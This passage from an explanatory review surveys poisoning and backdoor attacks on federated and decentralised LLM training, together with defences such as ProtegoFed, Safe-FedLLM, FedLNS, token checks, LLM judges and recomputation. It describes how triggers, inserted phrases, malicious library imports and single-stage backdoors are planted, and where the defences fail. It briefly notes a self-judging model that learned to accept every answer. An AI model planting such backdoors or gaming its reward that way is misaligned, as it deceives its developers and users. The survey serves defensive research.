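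The transform probably contributes little. As defined in the paper, it works like a rotation, which preserves all lengths and angles. Both lists in the example have a length of 10 and are at a right angle to each other, before and after the transform. Clustering by distance or angle should therefore find much the same groups in the original gradients, unless the software discards some frequencies. The paper compares several versions of the method but none without the transform. A simpler explanation for the method's success is that all the poisoned examples ended in the same malicious sentence, so their gradients were alike, while the clean answers all differed.

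### What ProtegoFed achieved

In the main test, ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all 16 combinations. Without a defence, the rate ranged from 21% to 99.9%. When each client separately ran GraCeFul, a similar method for a single dataset, the rate also fell to zero on one of the four datasets, but it was as high as 94% on the others. ProtegoFed worked on nine models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and took about 13 seconds, roughly 1% of the training time.

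ProtegoFed also removed some clean examples. On the smallest model, it caught 94.8% of the poison, but its F1 score of 68% implies that nearly half of the examples it removed were clean, which would be about 420 of the 4,500 clean examples. Accuracy did not fall, and when there was no poison, ProtegoFed lowered it by less than one percentage point on each dataset. Zhao and colleagues do not report which clean examples it removed. If they were mostly unusual ones, like the fox pictures in the earlier example, the loss would hardly affect average accuracy.

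The exchange of averages matters most when some clients have more poison than clean data, because the largest group in their data is then the poison. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% poison. The rest had 70% poison and were split equally between two attacks, each with its own trigger and malicious output. Clients found 11% of the poisoned examples when working alone and 99% with the global average. Although the clean averages came from a minority of clients, they formed the largest of three groups. If the other 60% of clients had all received the same poison, the server would probably have chosen the poison as its model of clean data.

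The test of ProtegoFed against an adaptive attacker was weak. The researchers linked one trigger to four different outputs to make the gradients less alike, and ProtegoFed then found only 62% of the poisoned examples. They point out that this attack worked on just 0.75% of prompts even without a defence. This disguise ruined the attack, but an attacker with more data or a better disguise might both avoid detection and make the attack work.

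ProtegoFed also depends on clients running it honestly. When 40% of the clients were malicious and skipped the filtering, the backdoor worked 40% of the time. Adding FreqFed to reject those clients' updates brought the rate back to zero. FreqFed alone had failed, so a federation that faces both poisoned data and malicious clients needs both kinds of filter. The server must also see each client's average separately, which secure aggregation would prevent.

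### Screening clients by a small part of the update

Two other defences from 2026 deal with dishonest clients and examine only a small part of each update. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated ten clients, some of which trained on harmful conversations. The harmful training made the model less safe in general, with no trigger needed. On a rule-based safety test using harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8 out of 100 when all clients were honest and 51.7 when three were malicious.

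The defence uses a probe, a simple classifier that learns in advance from updates known to be harmless or harmful. It takes the changes to the B tables in the model's first layer, scales them to a length of one to get $x$, and calculates the probability that they are malicious:

$$s = \sigma(a \cdot x + c).$$

Here $a$ and $c$ are the numbers the probe has learned, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The server gives suspicious clients less weight in the average.

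Tao and colleagues tested three versions. The first checks each of a client's ten training steps, and the second checks only its final update. In the third, the client also trains a "shadow" adapter that is used only for inspection and never enters the shared model. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the shadow adapter's steps, the client's weight is $(1-\rho)^7$. One flagged step in ten cuts the weight to 0.48, and five cut it to less than 0.01.

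With three malicious clients, the three versions scored 88.9, 84.4 and 91.9. The best of seven established defences scored 61.7, and Multi-Krum scored 60.2. The shadow version still reached 94.0 when half the clients were malicious.

This comparison put the older methods at a disadvantage because only three clients took part in each round. With three clients, Krum's guarantee holds only if none of them is malicious. When three of ten clients are malicious, a random draw of three contains a malicious majority 18% of the time. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on harmful updates based on the same data collections that the attackers used, though not on the same examples.

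The probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes, so the first two versions fix each client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds. A client that behaves well for those 20 rounds could then attack for the remaining 80 with full weight. The shadow version avoids this problem but relies on each client training both adapters on the same data, and a dishonest client could train the shadow adapter on harmless examples. Tao and colleagues also acknowledge that all adapters must start from the same random numbers as the adapters used to train the probe, and that a probe for one model may work poorly on another.

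*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, August 2026) presents a method that needs no labelled attacks. It examines normalisation layers, which keep the numbers passing through a model within a steady range. These layers have few parameters, typically one scale and perhaps one shift for each number.

The server stores each client's latest change to these parameters. For each parameter, it calculates the median $m$ of the stored changes and their median distance $d$ from $m$. A client whose change is $s$ gets the score $(s-m)/d$. Suppose the stored changes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 12. The median is 3 and the median distance is 1, so the client that sent 12 scores 9. If the server used the mean and standard deviation instead, that client would score less than 2, because its own value inflates both.

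The server then tests whether the clients in the current round look like one group or two. If they look like one, it accepts them all. If they look like two, it keeps the group closer to the stored medians. Unlike GShield, FedLNS needs no safe rounds, keeps its reference up to date and does not have to split honest clients into two groups. But it must identify clients from round to round, and it assumes that fewer than half of them are malicious. It also doesn't start changing the model until half of the clients have taken part, which takes about seven rounds if a random tenth take part each time.

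Li and colleagues tested FedLNS with 200 clients and three kinds of small language model, which they trained from scratch. Malicious clients replaced every token that the model was supposed to predict with a random one. These are the perplexities with 40% malicious clients, where lower is better:

| Model and text | Data | FedLNS | Best of six other methods | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, WikiText | IID | 1,282 | 1,450 | 11.6% |
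| GPT-style, WikiText | Non-IID | 1,287 | 1,580 | 18.6% |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | IID | 698 | 726 | 3.9% |
| BERT-style, Shakespeare | Non-IID | 658 | 732 | 10.1% |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | IID | 217 | 229 | 5.0% |
| LLaMA-style, Stack Overflow | Non-IID | 220 | 233 | 5.7% |

On WikiText with IID data, raising the malicious share from 0% to 40% increased perplexity by 2.8% with FedLNS, compared with 28% with plain averaging.

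However, these were poor models. A perplexity of 1,282 is about the same uncertainty as choosing among 1,282 equally likely tokens. Random targets are also a crude attack, and Li and colleagues exclude attackers who imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. For every method, they report results from the round with the lowest test loss, so a collapse later in training would not appear.

The three defences address different problems:

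| | ProtegoFed | Safe-FedLLM | FedLNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the poison | Users and data suppliers | Malicious clients | Malicious clients |
| What it examines | The gradient of each example | Adapter changes in the first layer | Changes to normalisation layers |
| What it does | Removes examples | Lowers a client's weight | Rejects a client's update for the round |
| What it needs | Clients that run the filter honestly | Labelled harmful updates | Clients it can recognise |

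If every client's data contained the same 10% of poison, FedLNS would probably find a single group and accept all the clients. Safe-FedLLM might detect the poison if its probe had been trained on similar updates, but it would then either lower every client's weight equally, which leaves the average unchanged, or skip the round.

### Poison in shared answers

When nodes share generated answers instead of updates, a defender can at least read what the others send. The weakness, as mentioned earlier, lies in the reward. The training method GRPO compares several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage,

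$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, usually 1 or 0, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training then applies this one number to every token in the answer, including any unwanted text.

Suppose four nodes each contribute three answers, and only the three from a malicious node are correct. Those three get an advantage of 1.73 and the other nine get −0.58. If six of the nine honest answers are also correct, the malicious answers' advantage drops to 0.58. The attack is therefore strongest while the honest models are still bad at the task.

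Blagoev and colleagues tested four attacks on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion parameters. One of the four nodes was malicious, so it supplied 25% of the answers. The tasks were school mathematics and solving mathematical problems with short programs. The table gives average results from five runs of 100 training steps, along with the effect of two defences:

| What the honest models learned | Result without a defence | Token check | Language model as judge |
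|---|---|---|---|
| To insert an irrelevant phrase | In almost 100% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| That 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Stopped it only after step 50 |
| To load the attacker's library in programs | In over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| To write needlessly long answers | Length more than doubled | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

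The library attack may be the most dangerous despite its lower success rate, because the library can be harmless during training and become malicious later. Two attacks were tested with the correct solutions hidden from the nodes, and both still succeeded because attackers could usually work out the solutions themselves.

A lower share of malicious answers weakened an attack when all nodes answered the same questions, but made little difference when each node chose its own, because the attacker then supplied every answer in a comparison group.

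The token check requires all nodes to have the same model. Each node runs the answers it receives through its own copy and rejects any that contain a token outside the model's 50 most likely choices at that point. An irrelevant phrase fails this test. But "5" is likely enough after "2 + 2 =" to pass, and the long answers pass because the model generated them.

The judge, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, read each answer and set its reward to zero if it found an error or anything irrelevant. It accepted only 1.5% of the answers with false arithmetic and 3.8% of those with the inserted phrase, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions from the mathematics dataset. A larger, 32-billion-parameter judge accepted 96% of the correct solutions but let through 37% of the answers with the inserted phrase, often without mentioning it. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models concentrate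 on the task and ignore unrelated additions.

Using the model being trained as its own judge failed completely. The model was rewarded for giving correct answers but not for catching bad ones, and it learned to accept every answer.

Neither defence can easily distinguish a malicious long answer from a thorough one. The researchers suggest a length limit, which has to suit the task. They did not test attackers who know about the judge and write answers to manipulate it.

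### One stage of a split model

Some projects split the model itself, so each participant holds a few consecutive layers, called a stage, and passes its results to the next participant. In April 2026, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues showed in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* that a participant with only one stage can plant a backdoor. They divided the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model into four stages and gave the attacker the second, where the attacker could see neither the text of the prompts nor the answers.

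The participants fine-tuned the model on conversations about finance. Afterwards, it complied with 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, compared with about 20% after fine-tuning without an attack. The loss on ordinary validation data hardly changed. Further safety training reduced the success rate, but the backdoor still worked in more than 60% of cases.

The attacker has to know the original model and which layers the stage contains. Ersoy and colleagues tested only one small model and leave defences for future work. The filters for federated learning cannot be applied directly, because there may be only one copy of each stage, with nothing to compare it to. A project that trains several copies in parallel could compare the same stage across them.

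Other backdoors are more fragile. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a similar backdoor by poisoning the fine-tuning data of models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Clean preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, then brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. The two studies differed in their models, their later training and how they planted the backdoor, so it is unclear which difference explains the contrast.

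But the backdoor had not disappeared entirely. In the smallest model, it worked almost every time when poison made up 0.5% (about 23) of the 4,500 examples that teach the model to refuse and no more than 1% of the preference data. When only the preference data was poisoned, it took 2% to get the same result. With a second method of preference training, poisoning 5% of the preference data had little effect alone but revived a backdoor from the earlier stage. A company that buys the two datasets from different suppliers and tests each separately could therefore conclude that both are safe.

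### Checks in decentralised projects

Amico and colleagues describe a network that lets participants use different models, so the token check is not practical, and poisoned answers can pass the network's ordinary scoring. Blagoev and colleagues warn that existing systems of this kind are vulnerable unless they add other defences. Payment would give participants another reason to cheat, but in November 2025 Blagoev and colleagues knew of no active project that paid people to take part in decentralised reinforcement learning.

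Prime Intellect checks outside contributions to the training of INTELLECT-2, its reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Outside computers all use the same model to generate answers. According to the project's 2025 technical report, they send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with each answer. Trusted validators repeat the calculations to confirm the fingerprint and look for signs that the tokens did not come from the model. These checks should catch most inserted text, but a long answer that the model did generate could still pass.

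A stricter check would be to recompute each answer exactly. Verde, a verification system from 2025, makes this possible by fixing the order of the calculations, which removes the small rounding differences between chips. If all nodes have the same model and the random seed behind each answer is public, anyone can regenerate the answer and compare it token by token. This would stop an attacker from inserting text, or from generating many answers and submitting the longest. Blagoev and colleagues think this could be a perfect defence for such networks, but they did not build it.

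Recomputation could also expose the attack on a split model, because the changes to the attacker's stage would not match the training steps. But like the proofs of training described earlier, it does nothing against poison already in an honest client's data.
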